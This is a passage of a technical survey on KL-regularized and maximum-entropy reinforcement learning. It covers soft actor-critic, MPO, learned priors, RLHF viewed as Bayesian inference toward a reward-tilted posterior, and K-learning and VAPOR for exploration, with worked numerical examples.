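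The sampling network was the awkward part of soft Q-learning. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, replaced it with an explicit policy from a simple family and derived the algorithm from *soft policy iteration*, which alternates two steps:

1. *Evaluation.* Keep the policy π fixed and compute its soft value, Q(s, a), by repeatedly applying

 Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

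 where the average is over the environment's next state s′ and the policy's next action a′.

2. *Improvement.* In each state, replace π with the member of the policy family that has the lowest KL divergence from the distribution proportional to exp(Q / α).

If the calculations are exact and the number of actions is finite, no round lowers the soft value of any state-action pair, and the process converges to the best policy in the family. In the four-trajectory problem at α = 1, starting from the uniform policy, the probability of going right at the first step rises from 50% to 58.6% after one round and reaches the posterior value of 60% after two. The gap between the bound and the log evidence falls from 0.050 to 0.0004 and then to zero.

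The practical algorithm replaces each exact step with a few gradient updates to neural networks. An *actor* network outputs a Gaussian over actions, squashed to stay within the allowed range, and *critic* networks estimate the soft values. The critic can learn from a replay buffer of old transitions because each update samples the next action a′ from the current policy. This *off-policy* learning uses far less experience than methods that must discard their data after each policy change.

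The direction of the KL divergence matters when the actor's policy family is too simple to match the target distribution. Levine gives the example of a one-dimensional action with high reward at −1 and +1 and low reward at 0. The actor minimizes the divergence of the policy from the target, so a single Gaussian settles on −1 or +1. Reward-weighted regression minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, so its Gaussian centres on 0, where the reward is low.

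Haarnoja and colleagues tested soft actor-critic on standard simulated locomotion tasks, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. They trained it with five random seeds per task and compared it with DDPG, soft Q-learning, the off-policy method TD3 and PPO, which learns only from data collected by its current policy. Soft actor-critic did about as well as the others on the easier tasks, and it learned faster and reached higher final returns on the harder ones. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than soft actor-critic and with worse final performance. The paper reports returns as learning curves, and five seeds leave considerable uncertainty about the smaller differences.

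Haarnoja and colleagues also tested a deterministic variant of the algorithm, without entropy maximization. Its results varied much more between seeds on the humanoid, which suggests that the random policy made learning more stable, at least on that task. They then multiplied the rewards by different constants, which has the same effect as changing the temperature. When the rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. When they were too large, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions. Replacing the random action with the policy's mean after training often improved performance.

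### Tuning the temperature, and later assessments

Soft actor-critic was meant to reduce tuning, but it still required choosing a reward scale for each task. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), turned the entropy bonus into a constraint. The designer sets a minimum average entropy, and the algorithm raises the entropy weight α when the policy's entropy is below that minimum and lowers it when the entropy is above. This largely removed the need to tune settings for each task. The paper reports substantially better performance and sample efficiency than earlier methods, including TD3, and describes tests on a real four-legged robot and on a robotic hand that learned from camera images.

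In the inference model, α is part of the definition of the optimality variable. If the algorithm adjusts α during training, the event on which the agent conditions also changes, so the final policy approximates the posterior for a temperature that the designer did not choose. The constraint on the randomness of the actions is easier to set than α because it does not depend on the size of the rewards.

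Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues used the graphical model more directly. They trained a policy with hidden random variables, then let a second policy choose the values of those variables as its actions. The first policy becomes part of the second one's environment, and the second has its own optimality variables. Each layer can in principle undo what the layer below it does, so adding one does not limit what the agent can do. The extra layers improved results on standard tasks, and the researchers also tested the method on a simulated humanoid with 21 actuators.

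Levine reported in 2018 that policies trained with maximum-entropy methods were robust to disturbances in robot experiments, although a detailed theoretical explanation was still missing. Two years later, Millidge and colleagues described soft actor-critic as simple, robust and state of the art, and wrote that algorithms from the inference framework often outperform their non-random counterparts. Neither assessment included a new test of the 2018 comparisons, which soft actor-critic's developers had run themselves.

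*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more cautious. It describes reinforcement learning algorithms in general as brittle and sensitive to their settings, and warns that small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm converges or diverges. This makes it hard to credit the inference framework with all of soft actor-critic's advantage over DDPG. The two algorithms differ in the entropy term, but soft actor-critic also reduces overestimation by training two Q networks and using the lower of their estimates, a technique that does not come from the variational bound.

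## From a uniform action prior to a base language model, 2012 to 2022

The machine operator, the gambler and the two-step agent all had a uniform action prior, so they began by choosing at random, and only the reward distinguished good behaviour from bad. An action prior can also contain knowledge. Researchers have taken such priors from the agent's previous policy, recordings of useful behaviour and planners. For language models, the prior comes from a network that has already learned to write.

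### Moving the prior into the reward

Levine can assume a uniform prior without losing generality because the prior and the exponentiated reward only ever appear multiplied together:

p(a | s) exp( r(s, a) / α ) = exp( ( r(s, a) + α log p(a | s) ) / α )

On the right-hand side, the prior appears only inside the new reward, r + α log p(a | s). Suppose the prior gives two actions probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and α = 1. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the posterior probabilities are 77% and 23%. The new rewards are log 0.9 ≈ −0.105 and 1 + log 0.1 ≈ −1.303. With a uniform prior, their exponentials give the same 77% and 23%.

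The KL-regularized objective splits in the same way. Its penalty at each step, −α log( π(a | s) / p(a | s) ), is the sum of −α log π(a | s), which averages to the entropy bonus, and α log p(a | s). Adding the second term to the reward at each step therefore lets a maximum-entropy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic, work with any prior. An action with zero prior probability gets a reward of minus infinity.

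The added term depends on the temperature α, so the designer must recompute it whenever α changes. Suppose the two actions both have reward 0, and the designer adds log 0.9 and log 0.1 at α = 1, then lowers α to 0.1 without changing these terms. The exponents are now ten times as large, which raises the prior to the tenth power. The odds between the actions become about 3.5 billion to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

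Entropy regularization is KL regularization toward the uniform policy, plus a constant α log n per step, where n is the number of actions. The constant changes the best policy if episodes vary in length or if the number of actions varies, as in the earlier example of the branch with ten actions.

Suppose an agent can either stop now or take one more step, in which it chooses among four actions, and all rewards are zero. Under the KL penalty with a uniform prior, both options have value 0, so the agent stops half the time. Under the entropy bonus, the extra step is worth α log 4, so the agent continues with probability 4/5. For a program that generates text from a 50,000-word vocabulary, each extra word could add a bonus of up to α log 50,000, or about 10.8α, regardless of the text.

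### The previous policy as the prior

In 2012, Rawlik and colleagues used the trajectory distribution of a given policy as the prior. They could then condition repeatedly, using each round's policy as the prior for the next, much as in Dayan and Hinton's rounds of EM. In a one-step problem, k rounds at temperature α give the same policy as one round at temperature α / k, so repeated conditioning approaches plain reward maximization with α fixed.

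Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, turned this approach into an algorithm for deep reinforcement learning, known as MPO. They start from the variational lower bound and let two distributions vary. The policy π acts as the prior, and q is the approximating distribution over actions. If π is fixed, raising the bound means solving a KL-regularized problem with π as the prior. If q is fixed, the bound depends on π only through the KL penalty, so raising it means moving π towards q. MPO alternates between the two:

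1. *E-step.* A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward of taking action a and then following the current policy, from stored experience. For each stored state, the program draws several actions from the current policy and reweights them, so that q(a | s) is proportional to π(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / η ).
2. *M-step.* The program fits the policy network to the reweighted actions by maximum likelihood. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies reduces the risk of overfitting to the sampled actions.

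The M-step resembles reward-weighted regression, but the weights come from a learned value function, so the program can compare many actions in one state without trying each one in the environment. The Q values contain no KL penalty because q starts equal to π, where the penalty is zero. The E-step therefore improves the bound without maximizing it. It finds the best softened choice for one step, assuming the agent then returns to its old policy.

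Abdolmaleki and colleagues found it difficult to choose a temperature because rewards and KL penalties are on unrelated scales. In the E-step, the designer instead sets a limit ε on the average divergence of q from π, and the program solves for the temperature η that meets it. Suppose the policy gives two actions probability ½ each, their Q values are 0 and −1, and ε = 0.1. Then η is 1.06, and the better action's probability rises to 0.72. If the Q values were 0 and −10, η would be 10.6 and the probability would still rise to 0.72.

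The "maximum a posteriori" in the name refers to another prior, over the parameters of the policy network. This prior is a Gaussian centred on the current parameters, and the limit in the M-step is derived from it.

The penalty has a different effect when the prior is updated during training. Soft actor-critic penalizes departures from a fixed uniform policy, so its final policy stays random at any positive temperature. MPO penalizes departures from the latest policy. This penalty limits the size of each update but disappears once the policy stops changing. Each round of MPO has its own prior and posterior, and the final policy is not the posterior of any one model fixed in advance.

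Abdolmaleki and colleagues relate this to TRPO and PPO, popular algorithms that also limit the KL divergence between successive policies, but in the opposite direction. They interpret both as performing an E-step with a neural network for q, which makes a separate M-step unnecessary. They tested MPO on continuous-control tasks, including control of a humanoid body with 56 degrees of freedom, and used the same settings in every experiment except for the number of samples collected between updates. They report that MPO often solved the tasks with about a tenth of the data that the leading methods needed.

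### Priors learned from behaviour and from planning

A prior from the agent's own previous policy contains only what the agent has learned on the current task. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the observation that people reuse the same patterns of walking and handling objects for many goals. The method captures such patterns as probability distributions over trajectories and uses them as priors for other tasks. Another version uses several levels of hidden variables so that different parts of the prior capture different aspects of the behaviour. All the experiments were in simulated continuous control.

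*Parrot* (2020) describes another way to use recorded behaviour. A neural network learns an invertible function that turns random noise z into an action suited to the current state. In a new task, the agent chooses z instead of the action itself. Suppose the useful movements of a gripper in some state cluster around 5 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. The function could then be a = 5 + 0.5z. An untrained agent that draws z from a standard normal distribution already makes sensible movements. If the new task requires a movement of 8 centimetres, the agent can still choose z = 6.

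Starting training at a good prior speeds up learning by making useful actions likely early on, but it does not change which policy is best. A KL penalty for moving away from the prior does change the best policy, at any positive temperature and however long training lasts. Fine-tuning a language model usually does both, starting from the base model and penalizing the new model for moving far from it.

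Some hierarchical methods use a prior at each level. In *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control*, Ha, Park and colleagues (2020) trained a low-level policy to carry out abstract commands and a planner to choose them. Their variational lower bound penalizes actions and commands for deviating from their respective priors. The planner simulates possible futures and weights each by the exponential of its reward. For a simulated humanoid with 197 state features and 36 action dimensions, a one-dimensional command was enough. After learning a few imitation tasks, the system could navigate cluttered surroundings without further training.

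The prior can also come from a planner that runs while the agent learns. *Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) draws many noisy action sequences, simulates them and weights each by the exponential of its negative cost divided by a temperature. It then moves its sampling distribution towards the sequences with the highest weights. After a few rounds, the agent executes the first action and plans again. Recent systems add a learned policy that proposes action sequences and a learned value function that estimates the return beyond the planning horizon.

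*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a mismatch in these systems between the planner, which collects the data, and the proposal policy. Some systems train the policy only to maximize the value function, so it can drift towards actions that the planner seldom takes, where the value estimates are poor. Others train the policy to copy the planner, which keeps the two close but can make the policy settle too early on a mediocre solution.

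Serra-Gomez and colleagues use the planner's action distribution as the prior in a KL-regularized objective. The policy only maximizes value when the penalty weight is zero and only copies the planner when the weight is very large. They report that on difficult control tasks, policies trained with intermediate weights learned faster and performed better in the end than those trained at either extreme, and that they also succeeded in some environments where both extremes failed. Because rerunning the planner for every stored state takes a lot of compute and old planner outputs become outdated, they also train a separate network to approximate the planner and serve as the prior.

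Published descriptions of such objectives do not always match the code. According to Serra-Gomez and colleagues, the paper on one earlier system says the system uses soft actor-critic, but the public code leaves the entropy term out of the value estimates. Another paper describes copying the planner with one direction of the KL divergence, while its code uses the other. Serra-Gomez and colleagues found that the direction made a notable difference to performance.

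### A language model as the action prior

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. A *base model* has been trained only to predict existing text. Developers then *fine-tune* it, adjusting its parameters to make its responses more useful or less harmful. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score for a response becomes the reward.

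The language model fits the decision problem as follows:

| Decision problem | Language model |
|---|---|
| state | the prompt and the tokens written so far |
| action | the next token |
| dynamics | adding the token to the text, with only one possible outcome |
| reward | zero until the response ends, then a score for the whole response |
| action prior | the base model's probabilities for the next token |
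| trajectory | the prompt and the complete response |

A token with reward 0 has an optimality variable that equals 1 with certainty, so conditioning on it changes nothing. Only the variable at the end matters, and one variable O for the whole response is enough. If x is the prompt, y is the response, p₀ is the base model and r(x, y) is the score, shifted if necessary so that it is never positive, then Bayes' rule gives the *reward-tilted posterior*:

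p(y | x, O = 1) = p₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / α ) / Z(x)

Here p₀(y | x) is the product of the base model's probabilities for each token in turn. The evidence Z(x) is the average of exp(r / α) over the responses the base model might write to the prompt.

With a fine-tuned model π as the approximating distribution, the earlier formula for the gap between the bound and the log evidence, multiplied by α, becomes

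E[ r(x, y) ] − α KL( π(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x) ) = α log Z(x) − α KL( π(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, O = 1) )

The left-hand side is the usual RLHF objective, and it equals α times the variational lower bound. Maximizing it therefore minimizes the fine-tuned model's divergence from the reward-tilted posterior.

The exact and variational answers agree here, unlike in the gamble. Adding a token to a text involves no chance, so the environment has no odds that conditioning could distort. Every distribution over responses is a product of next-token distributions, so a policy can match the posterior exactly, though a network with limited capacity may not. The two answers no longer agree when tools or users add text mid-episode, because the model doesn't choose that text.

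The correct probability of a single token depends on what could follow it:

p(token | text so far, O = 1) = p₀(token | text so far) × β(text with the token) / β(text so far)

The backward message β is the average of exp(r / α) over the ways the base model might finish the text. Rescaling each token's probability by a score for the text so far gives a different distribution, unless the score estimates this average. Training a network on the KL-regularized objective avoids calculating the messages explicitly.

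The prompt needs separate treatment because it is the starting state, which the model does not choose. Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and conditioning means keeping only the acceptable responses. The base model's responses are acceptable 90% of the time for the first prompt and 10% for the second. If it writes 1,000 responses to each, 900 and 100 remain, so conditioning the joint distribution of prompts and responses raises the first prompt's probability from 50% to 90%. The posterior over responses to each prompt is the same as if the model were conditioned on each prompt separately.

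The standard objective averages over prompts as users send them, just as the variational method keeps the true dynamics. The log of the overall acceptance rate is log 0.5 = −0.69, while the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1 is −1.20. This gap remains even if the model matches the posterior for each prompt. In practice, a developer who trains on the 1,000 surviving responses without rebalancing trains mostly on the easy prompt.

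### Why text needs an informative prior

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. A uniform prior treats them as equally likely, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Suppose that 10³⁰ of them make sense and have the same reward, and that the rest all have the same lower reward. The posterior then gives sensible strings at least half its probability only if the two rewards differ by at least α log 10⁶⁴, about 147α. The reward model would also have to recognize every kind of nonsense, although it was trained on responses written by people or language models.

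An agent that started from the uniform policy would have to write about 10⁶⁴ strings to find a sensible one, so trial and error would not help. A base model has already learned which strings make sense. If one in a hundred of its responses meets some further requirement, conditioning on that requirement gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is log 100, or 4.6 nats, compared with 147 for the uniform prior.

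The earlier problem with four trajectories shows how an informative prior changes the answer. Treat "left" and "right" as the possible first tokens and "up" and "down" as the possible second ones. Suppose the base model strongly prefers to start with "left". The rewards are the same as before, with α = 1:

| Response | Base probability | Probability that O = 1 | Product | Posterior | Posterior under a uniform prior |
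|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, up | 0.45 | 1/4 | 0.1125 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| left, down | 0.45 | 1/4 | 0.1125 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| right, up | 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.0250 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| right, down | 0.05 | 1/4 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The response "right, up" has the highest reward, and conditioning nearly doubles its probability, but it is still unlikely because the base model seldom writes it. The backward message is ¼ after "left" and ⅜ after "right", the average of ½ and ¼. The probability of starting with "right" rises only from 10% to 14%. Lowering the temperature gives the reward more influence:

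| α | Probability of "right, up" | Expected reward | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 17% | −1.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 63% | −0.95 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 98% | −0.71 | 2.85 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | −0.69 | 3.00 |

In the last row, the model always writes the same response. Without the KL penalty, this is the best policy.

### Distribution collapse

Maximizing expected reward alone means giving all the probability to the highest-scoring text, or sharing it among texts that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome *distribution collapse*. They cite signs of it in models trained for reward, which became less fluent, less varied and more repetitive. The examples include translation, summarization, story writing, dialogue and computer code.

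Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from insufficient exploration, in which the agent settles on a response before finding a better one, and from a badly specified reward, which favours responses people do not want. Collapse would occur even if the model explored perfectly and the reward captured human preferences exactly, because the objective penalizes putting any probability on a response other than the best. People may like one joke slightly more than all the others, but someone who asks a model for jokes does not want to hear that joke every time.

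This argument is weaker when the user wants one good answer, such as a translation or a summary. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this but see advantages in keeping the whole distribution even then. The spread of a model's answers can show how uncertain it is. The most probable output is also often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can find better ones, for example by sampling several answers to a question and taking the most common.

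Jaques and colleagues had penalized the KL divergence from a pretrained language model in 2017 and 2019, and Ziegler and colleagues made the penalty part of the RLHF recipe in 2019. In the view of Korbak and colleagues, the penalty was popular but its motivation was not widely understood. One can describe it as ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward:

r(x, y) + α log( p₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

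This reward depends on the policy itself, so the same response can earn less after training because the model has become more likely to write it. Korbak and colleagues regard this description as correct but unhelpful, since it doesn't explain why the reward should include a term that depends on the policy. That term follows from Bayes' rule when one treats the base model as a prior and uses variational inference.

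In their appendix, the reward is the log probability that a text is non-offensive, with α = 1. O then equals 1 if the text is non-offensive, and the posterior is the base model conditioned on writing non-offensive text. If the base model writes one of two texts with equal probability, and the texts are non-offensive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, their posterior probabilities are 75% and 25%. Maximizing the reward without the penalty would produce only the first text.

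### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues divide fine-tuning into two tasks. *Modelling* means choosing a target distribution that describes the desired behaviour. *Inference* means finding a way to sample from that distribution or something close to it. The reward-tilted posterior is one possible target. If a dialogue system must never use a curse word, the target can instead give such texts zero probability and keep the base model's relative probabilities for everything else. (In their formula for this case, the values 1 and 0 are the wrong way round.)

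Different methods can also be used to pursue the same target. KL-regularized training fits a new set of parameters, while *rejection sampling* leaves the model unchanged, draws responses from it and discards the unacceptable ones. Other methods change the probabilities of tokens as the model writes. Korbak and colleagues treat these as different inference methods, and they think that separating the target from the method helps to diagnose failures. If a fine-tuned model behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the training did not get close enough to it. These faults need different remedies, because training harder towards a wrong target can make behaviour worse.

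Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is a suitable framework for this kind of fine-tuning. Their main evidence is a comparison with *generative distributional control*, which moves the model towards a target distribution without maximizing an expected reward. It minimizes the KL divergence of the target from the model, the opposite direction from the variational method. They report that its results are comparable to those of KL-regularized training. They credit the success of RLHF to distribution matching, because reward maximization degenerates without the KL penalty and distribution matching works even without reinforcement learning.

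The comparison is suggestive, but it leaves other explanations open. Collapse is the optimum of the unpenalized objective, and training that stops early may never reach it. Training can also stay near the base model by limiting the size of its updates, as MPO does with its moving prior. The KL-regularized objective has the same optimum whether or not it is called Bayesian inference, so the name cannot by itself improve the trained model. It is useful if it leads developers to better targets or methods.

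In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) argues that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. He also applies conditioning during pretraining, while the model is still learning from internet text. Each piece of text gets a score for how well it agrees with human preferences, and the model learns to predict text given its score. One then conditions on a good score to get good behaviour. Korbak reports that this method gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other ways he tried of using feedback during pretraining. Using feedback from the beginning also tended to work better than adding it only during supervised fine-tuning.

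Korbak, Perez and Buckley also acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that the fine-tuned model can exploit its errors. In the two RLHF studies the paper cites, annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons, which makes it unclear what the correct reward would be. If the reward is mistaken, conditioning on it gives the wrong distribution even when the inference is exact.

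They also admit that the Bayesian account gives little help in choosing settings such as the temperature α, and that it does not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model throughout RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. A partial explanation is possible if the rewards of the base model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The reward-tilted posterior then has an average reward σ² / α higher than the base model's and a KL divergence of σ² / (2α²) from it, so the gain in reward is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this compares posteriors at different temperatures, whereas a training run approaches a single posterior, so the explanation works only if the models along the way resemble posteriors at higher temperatures.

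### When the update is exactly a posterior

A KL-regularized update can be called Bayesian because its formula has the form of Bayes' rule or, more strictly, because the new policy is a true conditional distribution in some probability model. Ortega (2026) studies the stricter meaning in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*. He fixes one joint distribution over a context, a choice and a signal. The policy before the update must be the distribution of the choice given the context, and the policy after it must be the distribution of the choice given both the context and the signal.

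For a language model, the context is the prompt, the choice is the response and the signal is O = 1. If the reward comes only at the end, Ortega's condition becomes

log( p(y | x, O = 1) / p₀(y | x) ) = ( r(x, y) − α log Z(x) ) / α

The left-hand side, known as *pointwise mutual information*, measures how much the signal raises or lowers the probability of the response. In the four-response example, it is 0.644 for "right, up" and −0.049 for each of the others. The difference of 0.693, multiplied by α = 1, equals the difference between their rewards. The reward difference between two responses to the same prompt can therefore be calculated from the temperature and both models' probabilities.

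However, the absolute level of the reward cannot be recovered from the posterior. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt raises α log Z(x) by the same amount and leaves the posterior unchanged. The posterior therefore determines rewards only up to a separate constant for each context, as Ortega shows. We cannot tell from a fine-tuned model's probabilities whether its responses to one prompt are all excellent or all terrible, or whether they are better than its responses to another prompt.

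For a single prompt and a reward with an upper limit, an exact model always exists, because the designer can subtract the maximum reward and define the optimality variable as before. Ortega's condition becomes restrictive when one joint distribution has to account for several updates. Suppose the base model answers "yes" half the time, and every user is type A or type B. Training with a separate reward for each type raises the proportion of "yes" to 80% for A and 60% for B. Each policy is optimal for its own KL-regularized objective, but if the user's type is the signal, the two policies cannot both be posteriors of the base model. The base model's 50% would have to be a weighted average of 80% and 60%, and any such average is at least 60%.

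An optimality variable avoids this conflict because it can also be 0. In the four-response example, O = 1 has probability 0.2625 and raises the probability of "right, up" from 5% to 9.5%. O = 0 has probability 0.7375 and lowers it to 3.4%, and the weighted average of the two is 5%. Ortega's framework also covers the reverse update, in which a response changes the probability of the signal. The probability of O = 1 is 0.2625 under the base model and 0.5 once the response is known to be "right, up", an increase by a factor of 1.9. Learning that O = 1 raises the probability of "right, up" by the same factor. Ortega shows that if the same reward values are used for both updates, this symmetry constrains them too, so a designer who has chosen them for one update cannot choose them freely for the other.

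Ortega notes that his assumptions are deliberately strong and that most KL-regularized updates are only posterior-like. In the offensiveness example with α = 1, the signal is an event people could check by reading the responses. Lowering α to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power, which amounts to conditioning on ten independent readers all finding the text inoffensive. A text that each reader accepts with probability 0.99 passes 90% of the time, and one that each accepts with probability 0.9 passes 35%. A general preference score usually has no such event, and the developer decides how much the evidence counts by setting the temperature.

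## Is conditioning on optimality the right inference for planning and learning? 2018 to 2026

Holding the dynamics fixed removes the optimism about luck that exact conditioning produces, but critics have raised other objections to the optimality variable. Even when the agent knows its environment perfectly, the entropy bonus can make the wrong action the most probable one, and computing a posterior can be a different problem from finding a policy. When the agent does not yet know the rewards or the dynamics, it also has to decide what to learn about, and the standard construction gives it no incentive to gather information.

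### An action with an unknown reward

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates the learning problem with a simple example. In each of many one-step episodes, an agent chooses among N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N always give slightly less, 1 − ε. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time. The agent initially considers these equally likely, and trying action 2 once reveals which is true.

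The example measures methods by their *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. An agent that tries action 2 immediately has a regret of 0 if the action is good and 3 if it is bad, an average of 1.5. An agent that never tries it has a regret of 1 per episode if the action is good, or ½ per episode on average. If there are more than three episodes, the agent should therefore try action 2 first.

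An agent that reasons in this way is already doing probabilistic inference, because it calculates how its actions will change what it knows. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is an inference problem even without optimality variables. The exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of actions, observations and revised beliefs, so it is feasible only in very small problems, and practical methods approximate it.

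*Thompson sampling* (1933) is one of the oldest approximations. Before each episode, the agent draws one environment from its current beliefs and acts optimally for that environment. In the example, the agent tries action 2 with probability ½ in each episode until it has tried it once. If action 2 is good, the agent on average waits one episode and loses 1. If action 2 is bad, trying it loses 3. The expected regret is 2, close to the best possible 1.5.

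Soft Q-learning does much worse. It replaces the unknown reward with its average, which is 0 for action 2, and then chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q / α), where α is the temperature. Every other action has a value of about 1, so the agent takes roughly (N − 1) exp(1 / α) episodes to try action 2. A lower temperature makes this take longer. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that even at the best temperature, the regret of soft Q-learning grows in proportion to the number of actions.

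The missing quantity is *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that the agent could reduce by gathering data. Action 2 would also have an average reward of 0 if it were known to give exactly 0, and then the agent would have no reason to try it.

### K-learning

*K-learning*, which O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018, needs only a small change to soft Q-learning. It averages the exponential of the reward over the agent's beliefs, instead of taking the exponential of the average reward. The weight of action 2 becomes

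½ exp(2 / α) + ½ exp(−2 / α)

instead of exp(0) = 1. With ten actions and ε = 0.001, the probability of choosing action 2 in the first episode is:

| Temperature α | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 99.9% |

K-learning also chooses the temperature, by minimizing an upper bound on the value the agent can expect. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate that this gives α ≈ 0.1 and a 94% chance of trying action 2 in the first episode. Once the agent knows the reward, the best temperature falls to zero and the agent always takes the best action. The expected regret is at most 2.2, however many actions there are.

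The same weights follow from Levine's model if we add the unknown environment to the graph as a hidden variable and condition on O = 1. The same formula made exact conditioning too optimistic about the gamble. Optimism is worthwhile here because one try reveals the reward permanently, whereas the gamble's odds stayed at 50–50 however often the agent played. The formula is the same in both cases, so the designer has to work out which one applies.

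K-learning separates them in problems with several steps. Its value for a state and action is

Kₜ(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + σ² / (2α n(s, a)) + ∑ₛ′ E[p(s′ | s, a)] Vₜ₊₁(s′)

where the expectations are over the agent's current beliefs, n(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken the action in that state, and σ is a constant. The policy and V have the usual exponential and softened-maximum forms. Next states enter through a plain average, as in the fixed-dynamics recursion, and the second term adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. Without the bonus, the formula is that of soft Q-learning.

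O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a relation between K-learning and the true probability that each action is the best one, which they write P(O):

V(s) ≥ E[V*(s)] + α KL( P(O) ‖ π )

Here V* is the value of the best policy for the unknown environment and π is the K-learning policy. The divergence would be infinite if π gave zero probability to any action that might be the best. Since V is finite, K-learning gives every such action some probability. In the ten-action example at α = 0.2, V is 1.88 and the right-hand side is 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.57, or 1.81.

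### Tests of exploration

The main test is *DeepSea*, an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner, drops one row at every step and chooses whether to move left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, which the agent reaches by going right every time. An agent that chooses at random in a grid of 20 rows succeeds about once in a million episodes. Before its first success, an agent receives only the penalties for moving right, and learning from them makes it less likely to succeed.

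O'Donoghue and colleagues ran soft Q-learning, K-learning and Thompson sampling on DeepSea, first with tables of values and then with small neural networks that took the agent's position as an image. In both settings, the learning time of K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled well with grid size, while soft Q-learning failed to learn the larger grids.

They also ran the network versions on *bsuite*, a collection of small tests for particular abilities. K-learning and the approximate form of Thompson sampling scored about the same overall, and soft Q-learning was much worse on the exploration tasks. Soft Q-learning was also worse on some basic tasks, which they attribute to tuning, since the temperature chosen for DeepSea was too high for problems with more actions.

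The tests were built to require exploration. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms derived from the optimality variable can perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty, and that the construction helps explain why some algorithms work. They object to calling the result a posterior probability of optimality, because it generally has no close relation to the probability that an action is the best one given the agent's data. Conditioning on Levine's variable is exact inference about the event it represents, and the dispute is over whether an agent that is still learning should care about that event.

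### Optimality as a visit by the unknown best policy

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, define the optimality event differently. In their definition, a state and action are optimal at step t if the best policy for the true environment would reach that state at step t and then take that action. The event has a probability under the agent's beliefs because the agent doesn't know the true environment, and so doesn't know the best policy.

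The requirement to *reach* the state is essential. In their example, an agent walks along a chain of L states. At each state it can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave the chain for zero reward. The last state gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent learns which only by getting there. The best policy goes right all the way if the final reward is +1 and leaves immediately if it is −1.

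Suppose the agent moves right at each state with the probability that moving right is best there. That probability is always ½, so the agent leaves with probability ½ at every state and needs a number of episodes exponential in L to reach the end. With 20 states, that is over 500,000 episodes. Soft Q-learning behaves in the same way. Under the redefined event, the probability that moving right is best is 1 from the second state on, because the best policy would be there only if the final reward were +1. An agent that follows these probabilities moves right at the first state half the time and then always continues to the end, so it needs two episodes on average to get there.

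Thompson sampling has the same consistency because it keeps one sampled environment for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, for each state and action, the probability of the redefined event equals how often Thompson sampling visits that pair, averaged over the sampled environments.

That probability is generally too hard to compute, so they approximate it by optimization, in a method called VAPOR. It rests on an upper bound. If an action turns out to be part of the best policy, its reward was probably better than expected, and the less probable that was beforehand, the larger the surprise can be. For a state and action with optimality probability λ and uncertainty σ about the reward, the expected reward given optimality is at most

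E[r] + σ √(−2 log λ)

Among the visiting probabilities λ that some policy could produce, VAPOR chooses those that maximize the sum of λ times this quantity over all steps, states and actions. When the dynamics are known, the problem is concave, so standard solvers find the best solution.

In the bandit example, σ = 2 for action 2 and 0 for the others, whose rewards the agent knows. VAPOR then maximizes

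2λ √(−2 log λ) + (1 − λ)

which gives λ = 0.44. The agent tries action 2 with probability 44%, close to the true 50% chance that it is the best action. The maximum, 1.69, is an upper estimate of the best policy's expected reward of 1.5.

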